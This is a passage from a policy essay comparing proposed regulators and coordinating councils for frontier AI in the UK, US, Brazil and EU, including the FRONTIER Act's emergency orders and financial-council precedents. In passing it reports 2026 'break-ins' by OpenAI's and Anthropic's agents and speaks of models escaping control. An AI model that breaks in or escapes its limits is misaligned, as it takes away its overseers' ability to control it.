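which simplifies to *d* ≥ (2 − *c*)/3. With no duty to explain, *c* is zero and *d* must be at least 2/3. If an explanation costs 1 point, *d* needs to be only 1/3. An embarrassment too small to matter in a single dealing can therefore make long-term cooperation much easier to sustain.

The deadline also helps detect withholding, because a regulator that refuses to share information must say so in writing. But the duty would not reveal when an agency falsely claimed to have shared everything.

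### The House of Lords committee's proposal

The Lords committee wanted a stronger body than an advisory council. In 2019 it proposed a Digital Authority that could instruct regulators to address specific problems. In 2021 it recommended turning the DRCF into a statutory Digital Regulation Board, which would resolve conflicts by directing its members. An independent chair, accountable to Parliament, would lead the board alongside other independent members. All statutory regulators with a significant interest in digital matters would join, and advisory bodies could take part in discussions of their own subjects.

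The regulators would also have legal duties to consult and cooperate with one another, and could share powers and regulate jointly. The committee did not want to merge them because it feared that a single regulator could become "unwieldy or unmanageable".

The government rejected the board in March 2022. In a written response quoted by the House of Lords Library, it argued that letting a board give regulators orders could blur their independence and make it less clear who was accountable. The board would also have to settle trade-offs that the government thought belonged to ministers and Parliament. In a debate that July (Hansard, *Digital Regulation*, 2022), the minister Lord Parkinson added that statutory bodies can be cumbersome to create and run, and that the DRCF's informality allowed it to work quickly. He also warned that a broader forum would make slower progress on particular projects.

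The government's main objection doesn't apply to an advisory council, because a council that can only recommend leaves each regulator independent and accountable for its own decisions, and ministers and Parliament can still settle the trade-offs. The point about speed still holds, since a council set up by statute could take years. Holmes first introduced a bill for an AI Authority in November 2023, and almost three years later Britain still has no such authority, whereas the DRCF was at work within months.

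Lord Parkinson also described a more modest alternative. The government planned to let Ofcom pass information to the CMA, the ICO, the FCA and the payments regulator for its online safety work. The CMA's Digital Markets Unit would have to consult five other regulators, and the ICO would have to consult relevant bodies when considering growth, innovation and competition. If confidentiality law is the main obstacle to cooperation, measures like these can remove it without a council. However, they wouldn't give anyone the job of looking for harms that no regulator covers.

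### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which Holmes introduced in 2023, would require a minister to create an AI Authority, whose main jobs would include finding such gaps in regulators' responsibilities. The Authority would also coordinate a review of existing laws, monitor risks across the economy and "ensure alignment of approach" among regulators. At the bill's second reading, Holmes told the Lords he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator".

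The Authority would still have some power over companies. It would accredit independent auditors, and every business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone involved in training AI would have to send the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used. Ministers could create offences and fines through regulations. These duties have no computing threshold, so they would cover small startups as well as frontier developers.

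The bill gives the Authority little influence over the regulators it is supposed to align. The Authority could not direct them, and they would have no duty to answer it, so a regulator that disagreed could carry on as before. The bill also does not specify the Authority's members, chair or staff, and it allows a minister to dissolve it with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The Authority would therefore be more secure than a forum whose members can leave, but less secure than a council that only a new act can abolish.

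Holmes's bill reached its third reading in the Lords on May 10, 2024, but went no further, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*. He reintroduced it on March 4, 2025. As of July 2026, Westminster Brief listed no stage after the first reading.

In February 2026 Holmes argued again for the bill and its Authority, partly because he considered British oversight fragmented. The government had identified thirteen regulators that should plan for AI, many of them without much expertise in it. He also cited Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 89 percent of the public supported an independent regulator. That figure is better evidence of support for a regulator with real powers than for a body that coordinates existing ones. The shortage of expertise is a stronger argument for his Authority, because all thirteen regulators could consult the same specialists.

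### The 2024 Senate framework

In April 2024 four US senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, published a framework that dealt directly with frontier developers (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). To prevent biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks using AI, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or intended for certain dangerous fields. A developer would notify the government before training such a model, secure it against theft and obtain a license before release. The license would determine how widely the developer could share the model.

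The senators suggested giving these powers to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new interagency body. They suggested modeling the interagency body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which brings departments together to review foreign investments for national security risks. Agencies would lend the new body experts in the four kinds of threat, who would work with AI scientists and engineers. The body would also report to Congress on new risks.

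This body would have coordinated agencies, but its role would have gone beyond advice, because developers would have needed its license to release a covered model. ControlAI, a campaign group, has also suggested that a CFIUS-like body could house an American regulator with licensing powers. This arrangement is attractive because several departments can contribute their expertise while the company gets one decision.

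The senators eventually chose a different option. With Democrat Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. The US Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024) records that the bill went to committee on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

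### Brazil's regulatory cooperation council

Brazil's Bill 2338 combines a cooperation council with a lead agency. The Senate approved it in December 2024, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. The bill would create a national system for regulating AI, which the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate. According to Brasil de Fato, existing sector regulators would keep the main role and have seats in the system. The system would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish only for economic activities that have no regulator.

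The bill also provides for a Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation, or Cria. Under one provision in a text from the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, the competent authority would work with Cria on a software library to support the labeling of AI-generated content. The power to punish companies belongs to other parts of the system.

The Brazilian arrangement is clearer than the British proposals about who leads. In Tele.Síntese's *Relator do PL da IA quer incorporar o ReData* (2025), Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the AI bill in the lower house, described ANPD as coordinating the regulators of telecommunications, health, water and oil. ANPD (2024) had argued that AI needs central coordination across sectors and that it was the most suitable body to provide it. ANPD had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some body does need to call meetings and prepare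 papers.

The bill is not yet law. In May 2026 Ribeiro proposed removing the Senate's list of high-risk systems and leaving regulators to classify them, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. This would make Cria more important, because without it two regulators could classify the same system differently. On June 9, Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro's report was unfinished and needed discussion with the Senate, according to TNOnline's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. If the deputies change the bill, it must return to the Senate.

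### How the designs compare

| | Digital Regulation Board (UK, 2021) | AI Authority (UK, Holmes's bill) | Interagency body (US, 2024) | Cria (Brazil, Bill 2338) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Digital regulators and independent members | Left to ministers | Federal agencies, not named | Sector regulators have seats in the wider system |
| **Chair** | Independent, accountable to Parliament | Left to ministers | Not specified | ANPD coordinates the wider system |
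| **Staff** | Not specified | Left to ministers | Experts lent by agencies, AI scientists and engineers | Not reported |
| **Powers** | Directs its members | Accredits auditors and receives training-data records | Licenses frontier models | Cooperates with the competent authority |
| **Duty to reply to advice** | None, but members must consult and cooperate | None | None | None reported |
| **Purely advisory?** | No | No, though mostly coordinating | No | Apparently |
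| **Status** | Government refused in March 2022 | First reading in March 2025, no later stage by July 2026 | Sponsors chose an office in Commerce instead | Passed the Senate; awaiting a lower-house vote in June 2026 |

None of the four proposals is known to include a comply-or-explain duty. The Digital Regulation Board and the Senate framework's body were meant to make decisions themselves, so they had less need for one. Holmes's Authority would benefit most. A single added clause would require any regulator that rejected its findings to explain why, without the Authority needing the power to give orders.

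### The EU's three advisory bodies

The European Union already has statutory bodies that advise on frontier models. Under the AI Act, they work alongside an enforcer with much stronger powers.

The AI Board is the closest of them to a council of regulators. According to the European Commission's *AI Board*, each member state has a representative on it, and one member state provides the chair. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein attend as observers. The Board helps national authorities apply the Act consistently and share expertise. It can advise the Commission on guidelines, on drafts of detailed rules under the Act, and on innovation and international policy. It first met on September 10, 2024, and held its third meeting on March 24, 2025.

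The Advisory Forum is for people outside the regulators. Its members come from universities, civil society, industry, startups and smaller businesses, according to Digital Watch's *EU strengthens AI Act enforcement with new expert bodies*. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats. The Forum gives technical advice on standards and on problems with implementing the Act.

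Frontier developers have more reason to pay attention to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including how to classify and evaluate them and how to assess systemic risks. They can also advise on cross-border market surveillance. Members of the Panel and the Forum serve for two years. Under the AI Act, the Panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then investigate, but does not have to.

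The Commission, rather than any of these bodies, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. A developer usually releases the same model throughout the EU, and thousands of products may be built on it. If every national authority supervised the model, the developer could receive 27 requests for the same test results and 27 different conclusions. Few of those authorities could hire enough people to examine a frontier model well, but a single office can bring the experts together and develop a consistent practice.

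The Board would also be badly suited to the job. Its members represent governments, so an investigation could turn into a negotiation among them, and a government might try to protect a developer based in its own country. A board that meets every few months can comment on guidelines, but it can't easily question engineers or decide at short notice what a company must hand over.

The AI Office also acts as the Board's secretariat. This gives the Board permanent support from people who know the models, but also makes it depend on an office whose work it may need to criticize. The Act does not impose a general duty on the Commission to follow the Board's advice or explain why it hasn't. National governments may not need such a duty, because they have other ways to influence the Commission. The 60 scientists have less political influence, so a duty to answer their alerts in writing would probably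 make more difference.

### A single federal center in Congress's draft

The main bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives in 2026 does not propose a council of regulators. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on June 4, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The official outline from Obernolte's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, includes no such council. The draft would instead establish CAISI in law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029.

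CAISI would receive reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also license private organizations to audit large frontier developers. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. This would remove much of the duplication among state offices that a council might otherwise have to resolve.

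Some parts of the draft do help regulators coordinate. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and audits, and auditors could refer violations to those who did. This information gateway wouldn't depend on CAISI's willingness to share information. The Commerce Department would also have to keep the draft's new testing program from duplicating the Energy Department's existing work.

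The draft would do less about disagreements within the federal government. CAISI would know far more about frontier models, but the Pentagon would still choose its suppliers and the FTC would still pursue deceptive claims. Congress could do both by adding a council in which CAISI presented its findings and other agencies had to answer recommendations based on them.

### Whether replies would be more than paperwork

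Skeptics can fairly object that a duty to reply makes agencies write replies without changing what they do. An agency's lawyers can satisfy the duty with a short letter saying that the agency takes the recommendation seriously and will keep the matter under review. Writing these letters takes time that officials could have spent testing a model or investigating a company. The duty could even make matters worse if the council began to count prompt replies as progress.

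The usual defense is that a reply is useful even if it doesn't change the agency's mind, because the agency has to state a position that other people can check and use. Even an evasive letter gives a legislator something specific to ask about. Will Hayter of the CMA told the Lords committee that regulators benefit when Parliament can ask the right questions, because it "helps keep us on our toes".

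The exchange over the Digital Regulation Board is a small example of both the use and the limits of a written reply. The government's reasons for refusing showed that it objected mainly to the board's power to direct regulators, which a later proposal could leave out. The government also acknowledged that some barriers to cooperation needed legislation, and it described the measures it was preparing. But it did not accept the board, and the committee had no further means of pressing the point. Ministers were already planning some of these measures, so the exchange is better evidence that a reply can clarify a disagreement than that it can change a policy.

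The committee had also asked for a joint committee of both Houses to examine digital regulation, including the work of the new board. The government refused this too, because it expected the joint committee to duplicate existing ones. The lesson for a statutory council is that somebody with power has to read the agencies' replies. A legislature could require an agency head to appear at a hearing after refusing a recommendation, or ask the council to state publicly whether the agency's explanation answered the council's concern.

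The argument for the council is weaker when an agency is willing to accept the embarrassment. If a council had asked the Pentagon to reconsider its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could have cited national security in one sentence and changed nothing. A request that CISA and the NSA explain why their reviews left out biological weapons would have been more likely to succeed, because neither agency had an obvious reason to defend the omission.

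## The case for one responsible regulator instead of a council

Critics of coordination would rather put the effort into one body that can test a model, judge the result and stop the release. If a council had asked CISA and the NSA why their reviews left out biological weapons, and both had answered promptly and honestly, still nobody would have tested a model for that risk.

A council may be too slow in an emergency. If a tester discovers that a released model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials may have only days to restrict it. A council would have to circulate the finding, meet, agree on a recommendation and wait for a reply, perhaps for 90 days. An agency with the power to restrict the model could act sooner, but only if its officials were sure that the decision was theirs. In August 2026, it was far from clear in Washington whose decision it would be.

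Skilled staff are also scarce. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, gives roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. If a government could afford 30 of them, a single office could form separate teams for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Six agencies with five engineers each would have only one or two people per subject, and a single resignation could end an agency's work on biology. Each developer would also have to explain its models to six groups instead of one.

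Shared responsibility makes it easier to avoid blame. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down a hospital network. CAISI could say that it had found the weakness but had no power to act. The Commerce Secretary could say that nobody had called it urgent, and the FTC could say that it had never seen the test. All three statements might be true. Requiring agencies to answer the council's recommendations helps a little, because it shows who refused each one, but it does not help with a risk that the council never raised. A single regulator has fewer excuses, though it can still blame the legislature for giving it too little money or power.

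The best reply is Freeman and Rossi's point that one agency can make up for another's failure. Suppose one well-staffed office misses a dangerous capability 10 percent of the time, while three thinly staffed offices each miss it 40 percent of the time. If the three err independently, all of them miss it only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so three offices look safer. But if all three rely on the same report from the developer, they may miss the same things, and the figure could be as high as 40 percent. Overlap is therefore most valuable when agencies run their own tests, but a shortage of engineers prevents them from doing so.

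A single decision-maker can also make a wrong decision quickly. The Commerce Department didn't need anyone's agreement to issue its export directive against Anthropic in June 2026, and it withdrew the directive 18 days later. A law that concentrates power in one regulator needs some way to correct that regulator's mistakes.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American attempt to write such a law is H.R. 9925, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, after splitting up their June draft. As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for frontier developers went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

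The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the three state acts but sorts developers into three tiers. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | No minimum | No minimum | Publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents |
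| **Large frontier developer** | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publishes and follows a risk framework, pays for a yearly audit, registers, and reports catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| **Very large frontier developer** | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retains a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A young company that earned $60 million while spending $2 billion would be exempt from the states' heavier duties but subject to the bill's. A company that had spent billions and sold almost nothing would stay in the bill's lowest tier, because the two higher tiers require revenue. This is a gap, since an unsold model can still escape control or be stolen.

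A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would do most of the work. This official would write minimum requirements for risk frameworks, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. This limit is strange, because better algorithms may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

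The bill also defines incidents more broadly than California's act does. Loss of control of a frontier model counts even if nobody dies or is injured, so the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents would have had a better chance of qualifying.

The private verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The developer would have 14 days after receiving an assessment to say how it will respond to the recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response is adequate, and the Under Secretary would have to receive both the findings and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the assessment. This resembles comply or explain, except that a company, rather than an agency, would have to explain itself.

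### Emergency orders and the exclusivity clause

A verifier that finds a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the Under Secretary, can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

The procedure begins with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A developer that waits until day 10 might not get a decision until day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45 at the latest, so in that case the Secretary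 would have five days to replace it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and requires written findings, and each renewal requires new findings.

The penalties are much larger than those in the state acts. Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who violates one willfully can go to prison for up to 10 years. But the bill gives the developer little protection in the first weeks. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a developer could lose 45 days of business without ever getting a ruling on whether the order was justified.

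The bill then makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground is unenforceable, and the developer can sue. This goes much further than naming a lead agency, because the other agencies can no longer act on that ground.

It would probably prevent some of the confusion of 2026. If Commerce had based its June directive on an imminent catastrophe, it would have had to describe the danger in reasonable detail and state what Anthropic could do to have the order lifted. Anthropic complained that it had received no such details.

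However, whether the clause applies depends on the government's reasons for acting. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model because of a contract dispute, and the FTC could sue over a deceptive claim. Commerce could restrict exports because it did not want foreign nationals to use a model, whether or not a catastrophe was imminent. Officials who wanted to avoid the emergency procedure would have an incentive to give a different reason, and courts would have to decide whether imminent risk played a "substantial part" in the decision.

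The clause also creates a single point of failure. If the NSA had classified evidence of an imminent attack and the Commerce Secretary did nothing, the NSA could only try to persuade the Secretary or the president. The bill does not require the Secretary to consult the NSA, CISA or anyone else outside Commerce before deciding.

Another gap arises before a danger becomes imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent-verifier model, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. Fathom has an interest in the success of verifiers, but its criticism here is persuasive. A verifier that finds a serious problem before the danger is imminent needs an official who can order the company to correct it.

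### An office created in one sentence

Critics also complain that the bill barely establishes the office that would carry it out. The Under Secretary's position comes from a single sentence in the definitions, which says that the Secretary will appoint this person. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes nine sections, and none of them sets up an office, funds it or lets it pay engineers more than ordinary civil servants. Yet the Under Secretary would have to finish three sets of regulations, including the rules for licensing verifiers, within 180 days of the law's passage. In that time, the Secretary would also have to appoint the Under Secretary, who would then have to hire a staff.

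The June draft had given much of this work to CAISI, along with an authorized budget. A separate Obernolte bill would still put CAISI into law and authorize its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced that bill. But the FRONTIER Act gives its duties to the Under Secretary and does not mention CAISI. If both bills passed unchanged, Commerce could have its testers in one office and its rule-writers in another, and its scarce engineers would be divided between them.

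Trahan has since acknowledged part of the problem. On November 19 she outlined revisions that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The revisions would also keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, so California, New York and Illinois might keep some of their requirements. That could restore some of the duplication the original bill would have removed.

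By the end of November, Trahan had not released the revised text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and a bill that has not become law by then would have to be reintroduced.

### Disagreement about which regulator

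Many members of Congress want an agency to be responsible but disagree about which one. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Republican Nathaniel Moran on the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

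A third bill, the American AI Security Act, would divide the work between Commerce, which would write the regulations, and the NSA, which would review models before release. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model.

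The Lieu and Obernolte bills could conflict if Congress passed both. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, another law can authorize a restriction on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly refers to the clause. Homeland Security could therefore have a shutdown power it could not use in the most dangerous cases.

These bills weaken the claim that a single regulator is the simpler choice. To choose one, legislators must decide which expertise matters most, and every candidate agency has a weakness. The NSA, for example, knows cyber operations and can handle secrets, but it has little reason to deal openly with consumers or small companies.

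### OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes a single expert body with less power. The proposal would make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI could hire quickly at competitive salaries and bring in researchers temporarily. Security and scientific agencies would lend it staff and share data on cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and it would have access to classified computers.

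Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. CAISI would also certify outside assessors and measure how much AI systems were speeding up AI development. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

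This is a good way to address the shortage of engineers, because it would bring them together in one institution with the support of the security agencies. But it does not meet the demand for someone with the power to decide. If CAISI warned that a model could help make a biological weapon, the company could publish the warning with its reasons for disagreeing and release the model anyway. Public embarrassment would deter some companies, but one in a close race with a rival might accept it.

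OpenAI has reasonable arguments for this limit. A new institution will make mistakes, the science of testing is immature, and an inexperienced gatekeeper could delay useful products for months. But OpenAI also benefits from keeping the decision. Its plan would let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time, even because of a lack of staff or equipment. Developers would have less reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, since an overworked evaluator would delay them less than a thorough one.

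### A self-regulatory organization

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants industry to pay for the expertise. On July 14 he proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release models in the United States. The plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly helped develop also follows FINRA.

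Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, gives the fullest account of how to build one. American frontier developers would have to join. A government supervisor would have to approve every rule, could demand a rule by a deadline, and could write its own if the organization failed to respond adequately. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The members would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own. The organization would audit developers and impose lighter sanctions, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines.

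The main attraction of a self-regulatory organization is that it can pay its staff more than a government agency can. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire, raise money and write rules quickly. But he argues that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, while it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organizations, including ones for securities, futures trading and the electricity grid. He also thinks a president would find it harder to control a private board than an agency whose leaders the president can remove.

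Critics worry that the companies would control their own regulator. Nguyen and her colleagues compare the proposal to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Thomas would reduce this risk by charging the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. That would help less with Google, which both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

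Nguyen and colleagues would go further and divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for the safety standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. This would make the system more independent, but several organizations would then have to agree on what a test means, which is the problem a single regulator is meant to solve. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call for a "neutral convener" to bring the organizations together while the system is being designed.

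Even Thomas's simpler version has two bodies, the organization and its supervisor. A developer could contest a finding through a settlement process, an adjudication, the organization's board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. This series of appeals is sensible for a dispute about testing methods but much too slow for a model that has escaped control, so the supervisor would still need its own emergency power.

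### A single regulator in Britain

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights urged the British government in September 2026 to create a single AI regulator. The recommendation breaks with the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators and goes against the Lords committee's 2021 warning that one digital regulator could become unwieldy.

How well that warning applies depends on the new regulator's job. If it absorbed the AI work of the ICO, the CMA, Ofcom and the FCA, it would need experts in everything from credit scoring to online safety. If it dealt only with dangers from the most capable models, it could be much smaller and would fill a gap left by those four. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* tentatively favors the narrower idea, saying that a new regulator for safety issues specific to frontier AI "may eventually be needed" and that ministers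 could hold interim powers.

Britain would have a head start with the narrower version. The AI Security Institute already employs people who test frontier models, and Parliament could give them legal powers instead of creating a new agency that would compete for the same staff. However, developers who now give the institute access voluntarily might become more guarded if its findings could lead to a fine.

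### Where supervisors should sit

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills offers a more general theory of what such a regulator should do. He uses supervision to mean giving officials both the power to gather inside information and the discretion to act on it. His model is banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees and ask for changes before anyone has broken a fixed rule. Under his proposal, a law would forbid companies to train models above a computing threshold unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could begin by spreading good safety practices and later, if they found serious risks, delay a release or revoke a license.

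Wills does not say which agency should employ the supervisors, but his argument implies that the people who see the information should work closely with those who can act on it, preferably in the same body. Supervisors learn what to worry about by watching a company over time, and they can respond in proportion only if they can also act. The FRONTIER Act separates these roles to some extent, because private verifiers examine the company, the Under Secretary receives their reports and the Secretary issues the orders. OpenAI's plan puts the information in one place but gives nobody the power to stop a release.

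Security is also a reason to prefer a single regulator. Supervisors with access to several developers' secrets would attract hackers and spies, and each additional agency with a copy would give them another target.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills warns against "mission creep" into areas that other regulators handle better, and would allow supervision only where no other approach to regulation can achieve the goal. His argument therefore supports a specialized supervisor for catastrophic risk, with the privacy and competition authorities keeping their own responsibilities.

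He also recognizes that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that can offer them much higher salaries. Having a single regulator makes this worse in one respect, since a company has to win over only one office. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post that builds on his work, finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power for such problems. But finance is an imperfect precedent for a single regulator, because several agencies supervise American banks.

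### Whether committees have "proved cumbersome"

That division among financial regulators is one reason for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US regulators created after the 2008 crisis. Thomas rejects this kind of arrangement in one sentence, saying multiagency committees such as the council "have proved cumbersome". The claim may be right, but his article gives little support for it. He does not describe a decision that the council delayed, compare the council with a single agency, or name another committee.

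Thomas's argument also concerns a different job, that of a supervisor that would approve rules, hear appeals and punish companies. A committee could easily be bad at this, since its members would have to agree on each decision and a company would not know whom to call. An advisory council makes no such decisions, so Commerce can still issue an order on the first day even if the council takes six months to write a recommendation.

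The joint rule for cars by the EPA and the highway safety agency, which Freeman and Rossi describe, is a small counterexample even for binding decisions. But two agencies are much easier to coordinate than ten, and these two were not responding to an emergency. The reasonable conclusion is that a committee should not issue emergency orders. Thomas does not address whether a committee can usefully advise the official who issues them.

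### The coordination that would remain

All of these designs leave other regulators with powers over the same companies.

| | Privacy | Competition | Finance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | General state privacy laws stay in force | An order against one developer helps its rivals | Banks may depend on a suspended model | NSA and CISA may hold the decisive evidence |
| **OpenAI's stronger CAISI** | Other agencies must act on any leak of personal data that CAISI finds | Developers want legal certainty before they share safety information | Financial regulators need to hear about tests that reveal new kinds of fraud | Agencies lend staff, data and classified computers |
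| **Self-regulatory organization** | Needs separate funding to assess effects on privacy | Needs an antitrust exemption for rivals who write rules together | The SEC, if it supervises, must borrow technical expertise | Testers need clearances and a link to intelligence agencies |
| **Single UK regulator** | Shares cases with the ICO | Shares cases with the CMA | Warns the FCA about models that its firms use | Needs the AI Security Institute's testers or results |

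The link with the security agencies is the hardest to arrange. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community should help evaluators design better tests without writing the tests itself. Results would be reported at three levels: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these rules in place before the first classified finding, because otherwise officials may classify more and more of the work.

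The other links also matter in an emergency. Suppose that on a Friday evening the Commerce Secretary suspends a model that a large bank uses to detect fraud and several hospitals use to find flaws in their software. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days, but its emergency provisions do not require the Secretary to warn bank regulators, health officials or CISA. A council could list whom to call and rehearse the first few hours with them, without having any say in whether the Secretary issues the order.

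## Whether councils without enforcement powers change what regulators do

In 2004 Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised the country's banks, rehearsed their response to a national banking crisis, according to Bdaily's *Treasury were 'flat-footed' over Rock* (2009). The exercise showed that the Treasury was not ready for a major bank to fail. The Treasury was still not ready in September 2007, when customers of Northern Rock began queuing to withdraw their money.

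The best evidence about advisory bodies comes from finance, where governments have used them for decades and have publicly investigated some of the failures. Even there, it is hard to tell what effect a council had. A regulator that does what a council suggests may have been planning to do it anyway, and a decade without a crisis may owe more to luck than to the council's work. The most informative cases are those in which a regulator had first refused to act, or in which council members knew about a problem and outsiders can check what they did next.

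| Body | Basis | Chair | Must agencies answer its advice? | Powers beyond advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tripartite Standing Committee** (UK, from 1997) | Agreement among three authorities | Treasury | No | None |
| **Council of Financial Regulators** (Australia, from 1998) | Charter agreed by its four members | Governor of the central bank | No | None |
| **Financial Stability Oversight Council** (US, from 2010) | Dodd-Frank Act | Treasury Secretary | Yes, for formal recommendations | Can place individual firms under Federal Reserve supervision |
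| **European Systemic Risk Board** (EU, from 2010) | EU regulation | President of the European Central Bank | Yes, for formal recommendations | None |
| **Financial Stability Board** (international, from 2009) | Charter agreed by its members | Currently the governor of the Bank of England | No | None |

### Northern Rock and the Tripartite Standing Committee

Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, set up the British arrangement in 1997, when he made the Bank of England independent. The FSA supervised individual banks. The Bank monitored the financial system as a whole and could lend in an emergency, while the Treasury was responsible for legislation and public money. The three met in the Tripartite Standing Committee to exchange information and agree on how to handle a crisis, but the committee could not give any of them orders.

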